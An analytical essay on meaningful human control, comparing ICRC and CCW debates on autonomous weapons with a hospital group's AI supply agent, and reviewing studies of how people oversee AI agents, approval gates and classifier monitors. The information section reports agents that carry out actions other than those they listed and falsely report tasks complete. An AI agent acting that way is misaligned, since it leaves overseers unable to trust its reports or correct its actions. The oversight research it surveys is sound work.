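The ICRC wants a treaty to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon. The first is any weapon whose effects its user can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. This would probably rule out weapons whose machine learning changes how they work after activation, and some swarms, whose behaviour a commander could describe only in probabilities. The second is any weapon designed or used to target humans directly.

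Other autonomous weapons would remain legal under a combination of limits:

- They may strike only objects that are military objectives by nature.
- Users must limit how long and over what area they operate.
- Users must limit the scale of use, including the number of engagements.
- Users may deploy them only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- As far as feasible, a person must be able to supervise them effectively, intervene in time and deactivate them. Where this isn't feasible, the weapon must destroy or neutralise itself.

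According to the ICRC, armed forces already observe much of this. They typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly away from civilians, and an operator supervises almost all of them in real time. The organisation worries that practice is moving towards more offensive weapons, wider categories of target and swarms. It also points to treaties that have limited weapons with similar problems. In 1907 states agreed that naval mines must become harmless if their user loses control of them, and the 2008 convention on cluster munitions exempts a weapon only if, among other conditions, it has fewer than ten explosive submunitions. Treaties can therefore set numerical limits, although the ICRC doesn't propose a maximum number of hours or square kilometres for autonomous weapons.

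### Decision aid or activated weapon?

The ICRC's position paper does not cover decision support systems, which are computer tools that help people decide. The ICRC covered them in a separate submission on military AI to the UN Secretary-General in 2025. The hospital group's system is hard to place in either category. At the approval gate it resembles a decision support system, because it proposes a plan and a person accepts or rejects it. After approval it books vans and orders drugs without asking anyone, which is closer to an autonomous weapon after activation.

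Even if the system is compared to a decision aid, the reviewer still has demanding duties. People who plan an attack keep their legal duties whatever tools they use. The ICRC accepts that machines can carry out some technical tasks, but it holds that people must judge whether the attack is lawful and whether the machine's processes are good enough for that particular attack. By analogy, the reviewer has to decide whether a transfer is sensible and whether the forecast behind it is reliable enough for this drug at this hospital. Fifteen seconds is very little time to judge the transfer and too short to judge the forecast.

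The comparison with an activated weapon fits some steps better than others. A reviewer who reads "Move 200 vials of an antibiotic from the district hospital to the city hospital by evening" knows what will move, where and roughly when, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon does not know these things about its strikes. The seven or eight service calls that carry out the step are more like a missile's navigation towards a chosen target.

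But suppose that another of the 40 steps reads, "If any hospital runs low on any medicine, send it a box from a hospital that has enough." A stock reading triggers the transfer, and the reviewer can't know which hospital will lose a box. This closely matches the ICRC's description of a target profile, with a shortage in place of a radar signature. With 12 hospitals and 500 medicines, there are 6,000 possible shortages, and any of the 11 other hospitals could supply the box, so the step covers 66,000 possible transfers. Narrower wording would quickly reduce that number.

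| What the step allows | Possible transfers |
|---|---|
| Any medicine, from any hospital to any other | 66,000 |
| Any medicine, from one named hospital to any other | 5,500 |
| Five named medicines, from one named hospital to any other | 55 |
| One named medicine, from one named hospital to another | 1 |

Even 55 transfers would take nearly 14 minutes at the reviewer's pace, longer than the whole review. The reviewer could judge them in groups and might conclude that the named hospital can spare a box of any of the five drugs no matter who asks, but nobody could conclude that about the first row. The ICRC's demand that users limit the possible outcomes seems to apply here with little change, even though the outcomes are deliveries.

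A step that specifies every detail can also change while it runs. The SAP design allows retries with an amended request, so a delivery the reviewer approved in one form may go ahead in another. Whether the reviewer approved a specific action or gave general permission therefore depends on how the planner words its steps and how freely the executor may depart from them.

### What the reviewer would have to foresee

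The ICRC doesn't ask anyone to predict the future in detail. In the earlier example, the reviewer couldn't have known at noon that a coach would crash at one o'clock. But hospital emergencies are foreseeable, so the reviewer should have asked whether the plan would still be acceptable if one happened. The plan would be acceptable if the transfer left the hospital with enough of the blood-clotting drug to handle an emergency that afternoon.

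The reviewer would also need to foresee what happens when calls go wrong, since the ICRC expects users to consider the risk of error and malfunction. If each of the 300 calls independently has a 99 per cent chance of going as the plan assumes, the chance that all 300 do so is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, and an average of three calls per plan go wrong. At 99.9 per cent, at least one call still goes wrong in about one plan in four, or more than one plan a day. The reviewer can't know which call will fail but could know what the software does next. For example, if the purchasing service places an order but fails to confirm it, the orchestrator may order the same 200 vials again.

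Some of the limits that the ICRC wants for weapons have useful counterparts in the hospital group. The least obvious is the restriction to military objectives by nature, which is meant to confine a weapon to targets that the user will still be right about when it strikes. A decision to move bandages will nearly always still be right four hours later, but a decision to move a clotting drug can become wrong in a minute. If the group adopted Amoroso and Tamburrini's middle position, it could sort deliveries by how quickly the reasons for them can change, and only those whose reasons can change quickly would need a fresh decision before the van leaves.

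The hospital system's four-hour plans don't strictly limit duration, because the old plan keeps running if the reviewer rejects the next one. A plan accepted at midnight would still be running at four in the afternoon if reviewers rejected the proposals at four, eight and noon. Careful reviewers who reject more proposals would therefore leave old plans running longer. The number of hospitals corresponds to area, and the group could limit scale by capping how much of any drug a single plan may take from one hospital.

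The requirement that no civilians be present has no close counterpart in the example, because every delivery is for patients. The example also lacks a way to stop the system. The ICRC wants users to monitor the weapon and intervene in time, and it argues that the duty to take precautions may sometimes require a commander to choose a weapon that allows this. It also rejects the excuse that a system acts too fast for anyone to intervene, if another feasible method would have left time. Under a similar rule, a hospital group that could have bought software with a pause function would struggle to defend buying software without one.

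The group can't simply copy the rule that a system must become inert when nobody controls it. A weapon that neutralises itself can do civilians no further harm, but a supply system that switches itself off may leave wards without medicine. A better rule might have the system finish the deliveries already on the road, start no new transfers between hospitals, and return ordering to the pharmacists until somebody accepts a plan.

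The ICRC's approach is harder to apply to the slow loss of the rural hospital's antibiotics. Because indirect harm counts, a reviewer who followed it would have to consider how each transfer affects the hospital's reserve. But the limits apply each time somebody activates a weapon, and the system in the example is in effect activated 30 times in five days. The duty to take constant care to spare civilians is broader, because it applies throughout military operations and not only to attacks. A similar duty would oblige the group to monitor the effects over the whole week as well as those of each plan, though the group would still have to decide how.

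### Without the law of war

The ICRC's argument starts from the legal duty to judge attacks, which Additional Protocol I defines as "acts of violence against the adversary". It reasons that a person can't judge circumstances they can't foresee, so there must be limits on what a weapon may do unsupervised. A hospital manager could reasonably object that none of this law applies to medicines. The duty to judge attacks doesn't cover the hospital group's replanning, and international humanitarian law doesn't set the size of a replanning cycle or require a pharmacist to judge each one. Pharmacists and hospitals have other legal duties, but those can't be worked out from a rule about attacks.

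The objection is correct, so the group can't be required to have a gate every four hours on the grounds that the law of war demands something similar of commanders. The objection weakens the rest of the argument less. If an organisation relies on a person's approval as a safeguard, the approval protects patients only from what that person could foresee, as with any decision made in advance. Limits on duration, area and scale help make foresight possible, so the case for them doesn't depend on the law.

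The law of war is also less definite than the objection assumes. Its unit is the attack, but states and lawyers disagree about where one attack ends, and the ICRC had to argue for its own reading. A hospital group deciding how much one approval may cover is worse off than a commander, though by less than one might expect. The commander can appeal to a text that others must also interpret, while the group writes its own rule and can change it whenever reviews become expensive.

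The ban on targeting people doesn't carry over, because it rests on the rules about surrender and the wounded and on ethical objections to machines that apply force to humans, neither of which applies to a transfer of vials. The rule for cases of doubt doesn't carry over either. Under Additional Protocol I, a person is presumed to be a civilian in case of doubt, so a commander who is unsure should generally hold fire. But a pharmacist who is unsure can't just do nothing, because patients may suffer if a delivery doesn't arrive.

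The ICRC considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime, partly because an enemy tries to hack or deceive them. Nobody is normally trying to fool the hospital's forecasts, the software makes similar decisions every day, and staff can compare them with what happened. A van can also turn round. These advantages would justify looser limits for a delivery than for a strike, provided that the group checks the results and can recall the van.

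### The expert group's text

While the ICRC was developing its position, a group of governmental experts met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. From 2024 the group's task was to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding whether that instrument would be a treaty. It met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

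Under the report's characterisation, weapons and "technological components operating together" count as a lethal autonomous weapon system if they can find, choose and strike a target, causing loss of life, without a human operator intervening. The expert group's earlier draft, *Rolling text* (December 2025), had required a "functionally integrated" combination. Aurel Sari discusses the change in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. For example, a military weather station may send data to a missile battery that could fire without that data. The station was not part of the weapon under the old wording but might be under the new one. The chair said that the meaning had not changed, which Sari doubts. He points out that in a network of sensors and launchers, the device that spots, checks or strikes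 a target may vary from one occasion to the next, so it may not be possible to list the weapon's components beforehand.

Composed AI systems have the same property. An orchestrator that picks from 200 agents while it runs may never use the same combination twice. To test "the system", the hospital group would have to test everything the orchestrator can call, which is much more work than testing the services it called last week.

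Just before the adoption, the chair put further understandings on record. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, he said that the characterisation depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. He also distinguished a specific group of targets that the attack's planners have chosen themselves, such as a particular formation, from a class of targets within which the system chooses. A system that chooses within a class still counts as autonomous. A named transfer differs from an instruction to help any hospital that runs low in much the same way.

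The draft under discussion in March 2026 called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", as Al-Monitor (2026) reported. "Context appropriate" is closer to the American "appropriate" than to Article 36's "meaningful". Agreement on the four paragraphs about the role of the human came late. On 3 September, the day before the adoption, the chair was still treating them as one package and moved them to an informal evening session, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

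The adopted report affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, told a preparatory meeting later in September that the text also specifies how people are to exercise this control, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

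States accepted these words but disagreed about what they require. Turkey declared before the adoption that the references to control and human judgement set no legal standard beyond existing law and don't require constant direct control. It also said that a weapon may perform autonomous functions within limits a human has authorised beforehand (United Nations transcript). Russia said at the preparatory meeting that human control was important and that each state should decide what form it takes. On such a reading, a commander's single decision at launch might be enough, and so might a hospital manager's decision to switch the software on. The agreed words are at least as vague as "meaningful", the term long criticised for its vagueness.

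The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from August, had urged states to keep the whole draft, including the detailed measures on human judgement and control and the requirements that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. It regretted that the draft no longer limited autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, and proposed restoring that rule and adding a ban on weapons triggered by the presence of people. States removed all references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability from the final text, which also doesn't mention ethics or design and development. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening it. The final text still restricts systems that cannot comply with international humanitarian law.

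A smaller change in the last week matters for anyone who has to approve something they didn't write. An earlier draft would have had states ensure an understanding of the weapon. The chair told delegates on 3 September that this was difficult to ensure, so the revised text asked only that the weapon "can be understood" (United Nations transcript). The phrase "in a position to understand" gives the tracing condition the same weakness. A hospital group could satisfy such a rule by keeping the software's documentation in the pharmacy, even if nobody read it.

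### The Review Conference

The convention's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November 2026, had to make the next decision. By early September, 76 states supported starting treaty negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch, and 70 of them were parties to the convention and so could vote at the conference. Austria said at the preparatory meeting that another mandate only to deliberate would not settle the remaining disputes. Together with Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, it proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports. Halfway through the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of such an instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

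The United States, Russia and Israel opposed it. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, and delegates spent much of the last night arguing over a handful of words, according to a Reuters report that The News International published as *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The convention works by consensus among its 128 parties, so the opponents could block an agreement without a majority. The talks ended after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November.

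The conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should be a binding protocol, according to A News. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that states now had a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument and that a binding one was still possible. The UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC, which had asked for negotiations in 2027, regretted the missed opportunity and reminded governments that, in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations. One diplomat from a country that wanted new laws told Reuters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

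Russia and the United States argue that existing law is enough, as Al-Monitor reported in March. Russia added in September that it saw no convincing case for preventive restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. Much of the ICRC's own reasoning supports part of the argument that existing law is enough, since it derives strict duties of foresight from rules that already exist. A new treaty would be less urgent if every state read those rules as the ICRC does, but Turkey's statement shows that they don't. The ICRC also wants prohibitions that go beyond present law, above all a ban on weapons that target people. The case for a treaty rests on both the disagreement over existing rules and the need for new prohibitions, and opponents have conceded least on the prohibitions.

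Some observers and former military officers now think states should consider a process outside the convention, as Article 36 has long proposed. If states stay within the convention, the expert group's recommendations will be subject to the same consensus rule in 2028.

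## 2025 and 2026: what people notice when they approve an AI agent's plan

The tracking and tracing conditions both imply testable claims about reviewers. If the approval gate makes the hospital group's system respond to reasons, a reviewer who receives a bad plan should usually reject it. If the reviewer is the person who can answer for the system, they should understand what the plan will do. Since 2025, several research groups have tested such claims by showing people an AI agent's plans, actions or finished work, often with a known fault.

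### Trusting a plan that can't work

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people recruited online worked with an AI assistant on six simulated everyday tasks. For each task the assistant wrote a plan in numbered steps and then carried it out. Three of the plans were good and three had flaws. Some participants could edit the plans and others couldn't, and half of each group could check and correct the assistant's actions as it worked. Everyone said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome.

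The table covers the two groups who could not edit, because they all judged the same plans. The last column gives the share of correct results when nobody intervened at any stage.

| Task | Plan | Participants who distrusted it (two groups) | Correct result without intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 11% and 20% | 0% |
| Pay off a credit card | Flawed | 21% and 11% | 78% |
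| Book a television repair | Flawed | 10% and 3% | 44% |
| Set an alarm | Good | 6% and 3% | 95% |
| Book flights | Good | 13% and 16% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Good | 19% and 19% | 6% |

On average, these participants distrusted about 13 per cent of the flawed plans and about 13 per cent of the good ones, so their answers did not indicate which plans had flaws. About half of their judgements were right, the same share as if they had trusted all six plans.

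The currency task is the clearest failure. The user wanted to buy euros and also sell dollars, and the plan put both transactions into one step. The software could perform only one action per step, so it always left one out. At least 80 per cent of each group trusted this plan. The step looks sensible to anyone who doesn't know how the software handles steps, so the result is relevant to tracing as well as tracking.

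Two other rows should be read with caution. The credit card plan had a flaw but still worked 78 per cent of the time, so trusting it was not foolish. The plan for Japan was good, but the assistant usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Across the experiment, 235 of 717 tasks with a top-rated plan ended in a wrong result. A reviewer can judge a plan correctly and still get a wrong result, because approval covers the plan and not how the software carries it out.

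Letting people edit the plans helped less than one might hope. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. On the currency task, correct results rose from zero to between 10 and 13 per cent. But editing made the good plans worse on average, and on the alarm task correct results fell from around 90 per cent to around 80. Participants who were more involved also reported a heavier workload. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

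In their experiment, He and colleagues asked participants about trust and did not let them simply reject a plan. Participants had none of their own money at stake, the assistant ran on an old model (GPT-3.5 Turbo), and all three flawed plans were for the riskier tasks. A pharmacist who reviews plans every day might do better. Still, the experiment shows that people can trust a clear, numbered plan whether or not it is good.

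### What a 97 per cent approval rate leaves open

The largest set of figures on approval in everyday use comes from the AI company Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, asks for permission before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests, and 62 per cent of users have either used that mode or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that operate a computer.

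Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" many times gradually stop paying close attention to what they are approving. That may be what happens, but an approval rate can't establish it. Suppose two hospital reviewers each accept 970 of 1,000 plans. The first received 30 bad plans and rejected all of them. The second received 200 bad plans, rejected 30 and let 170 run. Only the first reviewer's decisions reliably track whether a plan is bad. Anthropic accepts that most requests probably concern safe, routine commands.

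Claude Code can also present a plan for approval, and users reject 39 per cent of these plans, a far higher rate than for single commands. The higher rate is not clear evidence that approval gates work, because this figure is also ambiguous. Users may read plans more carefully, but the plans may also be worse, or users may reject a sound plan because they have changed their minds about what they want.

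Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on code that was not their own. Once in each session, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it was harmless, because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command.

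Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic does not say how it chose when each tester saw a dangerous command, so differences between testers may explain part of the drop.

An automated classifier, which checks each action the agent proposes, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. People stopped only six that the classifier allowed. Using both would have stopped 943, raising the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. Anthropic has since made the classifier the default for most individual users, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

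Anthropic ran this study itself, and the result supports a change to its own product. The testers had little to lose if someone else's code broke, and Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands they refused. Most importantly, they saw commands in the middle of other work, while a hospital reviewer sees two plans in a shift and has ten minutes for each. The experiment gives strong evidence that frequent approval of small actions fails the tracking condition, and much weaker evidence about a gate between cycles.

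### Checking without finding

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found in *Looks Fine to Me* that reviewers often miss faults even when they look. They asked 36 people with some knowledge of the Python programming language to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not detect. The researchers had warned everyone that those tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

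In one task, the code had to add up a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, and the agent's version ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the error, but a participant could find it by entering a charge and an equal refund, since the balance should then be zero.

The researchers followed each of the 71 attempts to see where it failed:

- In 65, the participant did some checking beyond the compulsory tests.
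- In 40, the checks concerned a risk that was relevant to the task.
- In 35, they produced evidence that exposed the defect.
- In 30, the participant recognised what the evidence meant.
- In 26, the participant then fixed the defect. Participants fixed two more by other routes.

Almost everybody checked something, and most of the losses came from checking the wrong thing. Five people had the evidence on the screen but misread it. A hospital reviewer could also check the wrong thing by carefully confirming that the city hospital needs an antibiotic and never asking how much of it the rural hospital has left.

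Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Each task involved a single function, a short piece of code, whereas the hospital reviewer has ten minutes for 40 steps. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, although there were only six people in the first group and seven in the second. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

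Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that leaving the final approval to the user does not establish meaningful responsibility. Their participants would have confidently approved the work without the understanding that the tracing condition requires. The study doesn't establish how often reviewers miss faults in general. The share of defects that participants fixed ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. The participants also reviewed finished code, which they could run, whereas people approving a plan can't run it first unless the software offers a simulation.

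*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of an agent that operates a computer. With a new display of the agent's steps, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Confidence is therefore a poor sign that a reviewer has understood the agent's work.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested ways to make people think harder about AI plans. They had 214 people review plans for five writing tasks, along with a draft written from each plan. They planted a fault in three of the plans: a wrong step, a missing step or several irrelevant ones. Before giving a final opinion, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step, another had to say what would happen if the most important step changed or failed, a third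 did both, and a fourth did neither.

People who named an assumption accepted faulty work least often. They did so significantly less often than people who answered the "what if" question, but not significantly less often than people who had no question. But after the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, those who named an assumption had less than half the odds of judging the work correctly that people with no question had. Ghosh and colleagues still recommend asking about assumptions. Their evidence is too mixed for the hospital group to expect that such a question would make its reviewers notice more. It also concerns essays and summaries that people read after the AI had written them.

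### The information that reaches the reviewer

Even an attentive reviewer depends on what the software reports, which is why Article 36 made accurate information an element of control. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes a preliminary study of people using agents that operate a computer. The most frequent error was that the agent carried out a different action from the one it listed. Participants usually compared the final screenshot with what they expected, and checked the history only if something looked wrong. Some overlooked the first mistake because the agent kept going and they expected it to correct itself.

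Shapira and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, observed agents that reported a task complete when it was not. False reports are a particular problem for a system that replans. Suppose the orchestrator records that 200 vials have reached the city hospital, but the van never left. The next plan will treat the hospital as well stocked and may send the next delivery elsewhere. The plan will look sensible to the reviewer, who will have no reason to object. Jenkins and colleagues add that another company may hold the logs that would reveal the error, and that an agent's confident account of its work can discourage people from checking.

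The summary can also be accurate but leave out what matters. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov and colleagues (2025) found that language models can miss morally relevant features when irrelevant details surround them. They tested models on written scenarios, not plans, so applying this to the hospital group is an inference. If a language model turns 300 service calls into 40 sentences, it partly determines which facts the reviewer can respond to. It might report the van's route and delivery time but omit that the hospital giving up the drug has the only children's ward in the district.

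Both findings concern the tracking condition more than the reviewer's competence. They show that a reviewer can receive misleading material, but not how often this happens at an approval gate or whether reviewers would notice. In July 2026 OpenAI described its move to monitoring sequences of actions, which is suited to detecting harms that no single action reveals. This monitoring may catch errors the reviewer can't see, but it doesn't by itself give the reviewer better information.

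### Planting faults on purpose

The hospital group could test its reviewers by planting faults in some of the plans they see and counting how many they catch. This would distinguish the two reviewers who both approve 97 per cent of plans. The first would catch nearly every planted fault, and the second about 15 per cent.

A pharmacist who doesn't review plans could prepare the faults by changing one step in a real proposal, and a colleague could confirm that the result would be harmful. The software would show the altered plan like any other but never run it, even if the reviewer approved it. It would then tell the reviewer about the test and show the real plan. Giving each of the three reviewers one altered plan a week would add 30 minutes of reviewing in total and delay three real plans by ten minutes each.

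The group would also need a sample of unaltered plans that experts, with plenty of time, had judged to be good, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every fault. If reviewers reject 40 per cent of the bad plans and 40 per cent of the good ones, their decisions don't depend on quality, just as trust didn't depend on it in the experiment by He and colleagues. Reviewers should also write down their reasons, as Ghosh and colleagues asked their participants to do, so that nobody gets credit for rejecting a bad plan because of a harmless step.

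After 20 weeks the group would have 60 results. If the reviewers had caught 30 of the faults, their true detection rate would probably lie between 37 and 63 per cent. Results for one person would be much less certain. A reviewer who caught all 20 of their planted faults might still miss one in seven over the long run, because someone with that miss rate would get a perfect score about one time in twenty.

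The catch rate would also help to estimate how many real faults slip through. Suppose that reviewers caught half of the planted faults and, in the same period, rejected three real plans that turned out to be bad. Then roughly three other bad plans probably ran. This works only if the planted faults are about as hard to find as the real ones, so the group should record results separately for each kind of fault:

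| Planted fault | What a miss would suggest |
|---|---|
| A step moves 2,000 vials when the hospital needs 200 | The reviewer is not reading the steps closely |
| A step takes a drug from a hospital with an outbreak that the reviewers have heard about | The reviewer is not connecting the plan with what they know |
| A call behind a step books a van without refrigeration for insulin | The screen hides the fault, and more attention would not help |
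| Thirty plans each take 2 per cent of one hospital's stock | Nobody can see the pattern across shifts |

The last fault needs a different method, because all the experiments described above planted the fault inside a single task. They can't show whether people notice harm that builds up over many reasonable plans. The group could replay a past week in a simulation, with the steady transfers added, and have the three reviewers work through it in their usual shifts. The group would record the first plan anyone objected to and how much stock the hospital had left by then.

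Testing also changes how people review. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed half of the hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is only suggestive. Participants also did better in the second half of the session, after seeing their earlier results, although practice may explain some of that. Reviewers who know that one plan in eleven is a test will probably read more carefully. If the group stopped testing after 20 weeks, it could not assume that the catch rate would last.

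A good score would support the claim that the gate responds to the kinds of fault the group planted, but it would be weak evidence about faults nobody thought of. It also would not show whether the reviewers accept that they may have to answer for the system, which is the other half of the tracing condition. The group could test understanding more directly by asking reviewers, before they decide on each plan in a sample, which hospital will have the least of a certain drug by evening.

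The same test could settle some of the arguments about how much one approval may cover. The group could randomly give reviewers a 4-hour plan on some days and a 24-hour plan on others, and plant the same kinds of fault in both. If reviewers caught half of the faults in the 4-hour plans, at 15 seconds a step, and a tenth in the 24-hour plans, at 2.5 seconds a step, the managers would know how much the longer cycle weakens review before they adopted it.

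## 2022 to 2026: design requirements beyond approving each plan

Planting faults can measure how well an existing gate works, but an engineer building one has to decide what to put in it. The tracking and tracing conditions give little direct help with this. If a system must respond to the relevant human reasons, the engineer still has to work out whose reasons those are and how software could recognise them.

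In *Meaningful human control* (2021), Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues tried to turn the two conditions into something a designer can check. The thirteen researchers, all at Delft and including van den Hoven and Veluwenkamp, came from engineering, computer science, philosophy, ethnography and design. They grouped ideas for meeting the conditions into four properties, which they illustrated with a self-driving car and with software that scores job applicants' video interviews. They did not build or test a system.

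### Four properties, checked against the hospital gate

**A stated moral domain.** Makers of self-driving cars already define the roads, weather and traffic in which the car may drive itself. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers to define what an AI system ought to do as well as what it can do. A hammer, for example, can injure someone, but that isn't an acceptable use of it. Designers should write this domain down and build the software to stay inside it, much as some aircraft refuse commands that would take them past safe limits. People disagree about moral limits, so the domain's edges will stay blurred, and a person must be able to decide when to cross them or whether to use the AI at all.

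The hospital group has no such domain. Its orchestrator may take any medicine from any hospital, and nobody has written down what a small hospital must keep.

**Compatible representations.** The people and the software each need a working picture of the task and of each other's limits, and these pictures must not conflict. A crash becomes likely if a driver and the car's software each treat the other as in control. The hospital group has two such mismatches. The orchestrator counts a vial as spare if the forecast shows no need for it, whereas a pharmacist would count part of the stock as a reserve. A new reviewer would probably assume that rejecting a plan stops the deliveries, but the old plan keeps running.

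**Ability, authority and responsibility in proportion.** Nobody should have more authority than they have the ability to use, or more responsibility than authority. If a car alerts its driver at the last second, the driver has the authority to steer but not the ability. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also describe a manager with the final say over hiring who "merely" signs off on the software's recommendations. The hospital reviewers are in much the same position. They have more responsibility than authority, and more authority than ability. Going by the log, they are responsible for the whole week's result, but they have authority only to accept or reject one plan at a time, and at 15 seconds a step they can judge only part of each plan.

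**The system's actions should be explicitly linked to responsible people.** Anyone who makes a morally significant decision about the system should know at the time that they are responsible for that decision. It should also be possible to trace any consequence back to the human decisions that led to it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement may be stricter than the original tracing condition.

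In the hospital group, the backward link leads from the missing antibiotics to 30 approvals by three people. It should also lead to the decision to build a planner that keeps no count of past transfers. The forward link is missing for that decision too, because the engineer who made it didn't think of it as a moral one.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues believe that a system completely lacking any of the four properties is not under meaningful human control. Having all four is not sufficient, and each comes in degrees. They don't say how much of each is enough, so the hospital group can use the list to find where its gate is weak but not to certify a repaired one. The evidence for the list is also thin, since it rests on discussion among experts and two scenarios.

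### Which person does what?

Amoroso and Tamburrini, who rejected a single rule for every weapon, assigned the human controller three roles. A *fail-safe actor* prevents a malfunctioning weapon from striking civilians. An *accountability attractor* has enough control over the decision for a court to hold them criminally responsible. A *moral agency enactor* ensures that a human being makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

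They proposed "if–then" rules to fit the level of control to the situation. The "if" part covers the weapon's purpose, where it will operate and how it works. The "then" part sets one of five levels of control, which they adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

| Level | Who selects the target | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person | Selects the target and starts the attack |
| 2 | The program suggests several | Chooses among them |
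| 3 | The program | Must approve before the attack |
| 4 | The program | Supervises and can stop the attack |
| 5 | The program | Nothing further after activation |

The hospital gate is at level 3 when the reviewer approves a plan and drops to level 5 until the next review. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require level 1 or 2 by default and allow less human control only where states had agreed on an exception. They would accept level 3 for targets that people had chosen during planning, because the operator then only has to confirm that nothing has changed. That reason doesn't apply to the hospital group, because its software chose the transfers.

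To reach level 2, the software would have to offer several ways to cover each shortage. With three options for each of the 40 steps, the reviewer would have five seconds per option. The group could instead offer options only for scarce drugs, where a wrong choice matters most. If four steps in a plan involved such drugs, the reviewer would have 12 options to compare and 36 steps to approve as before.

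Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, criticises an earlier framework for weapons because the operator is the only human it includes. His own framework starts with the technology and its user, then adds designers, trainers and the surroundings, and finally regulators and society. For each group, a designer asks how that group can influence the system and improve that influence over time.

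People and learning software get better through use, which Calvert calls proximal updating. Designers, trainers and regulators also make deliberate improvements, which he calls distal updating. The hospital reviewers get little of either. They never see what happened after the transfers they approved, so with practice they read plans faster but don't learn which ones were bad.

Calvert also adds redundancy, a backup for when the main form of control fails, which earlier theory had left out. He admits that his framework captures tracking less well than tracing, because somebody still has to define the human reasons for each system. He found no framework for applying meaningful human control in health care, because a clinician has always been clearly in charge of the tools. People are less clearly in charge of software that sends out vans between reviews.

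### Setting the terms in advance

Baum and colleagues argue that a person who only reacts to an agent will always be either too closely involved or too late to intervene, so the person must also do some of the work before the agent starts.

Baum and colleagues draw on Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied how people supervise automated machines. Sheridan divided the job into planning, teaching the computer, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. The more a machine does on its own, the less closely a person can monitor it, so control depends more on planning, teaching and learning. Managers face a similar problem when they delegate, but they can rely on a colleague's training and ask whether the colleague sees why something matters. An AI agent may answer such a question well and still act differently. Baum and colleagues therefore want the person to write the reasons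 down in what they call a normative agenda. It has four kinds of content, which the table illustrates with invented entries for the hospital group.

| Content | What it specifies | A possible entry for the hospital group |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What the agent should pursue, and which aim wins in a conflict | Cover shortages, but keep every hospital able to treat emergencies |
| Boundaries | What it may and may not do | Never move the last box of a drug |
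| Considerations | Values and duties for cases the rules don't settle | A remote hospital needs a larger reserve, because help takes longer to arrive |
| Escalation triggers | When it must hand the decision to a person | A recall, a major accident or a forecast far outside its usual range |

Nobody can complete such an agenda at the first attempt, so the person sets one, lets the agent work under it, then inspects the agent's trajectory and revises the agenda. In one example, an AI secretary forwards an unpublished manuscript whenever a correspondent has a good reason to see it. After half a dozen such messages, confidential work has spread further than the head of the research group would have allowed. She may discover only then that she wants a stricter rule than her institution's.

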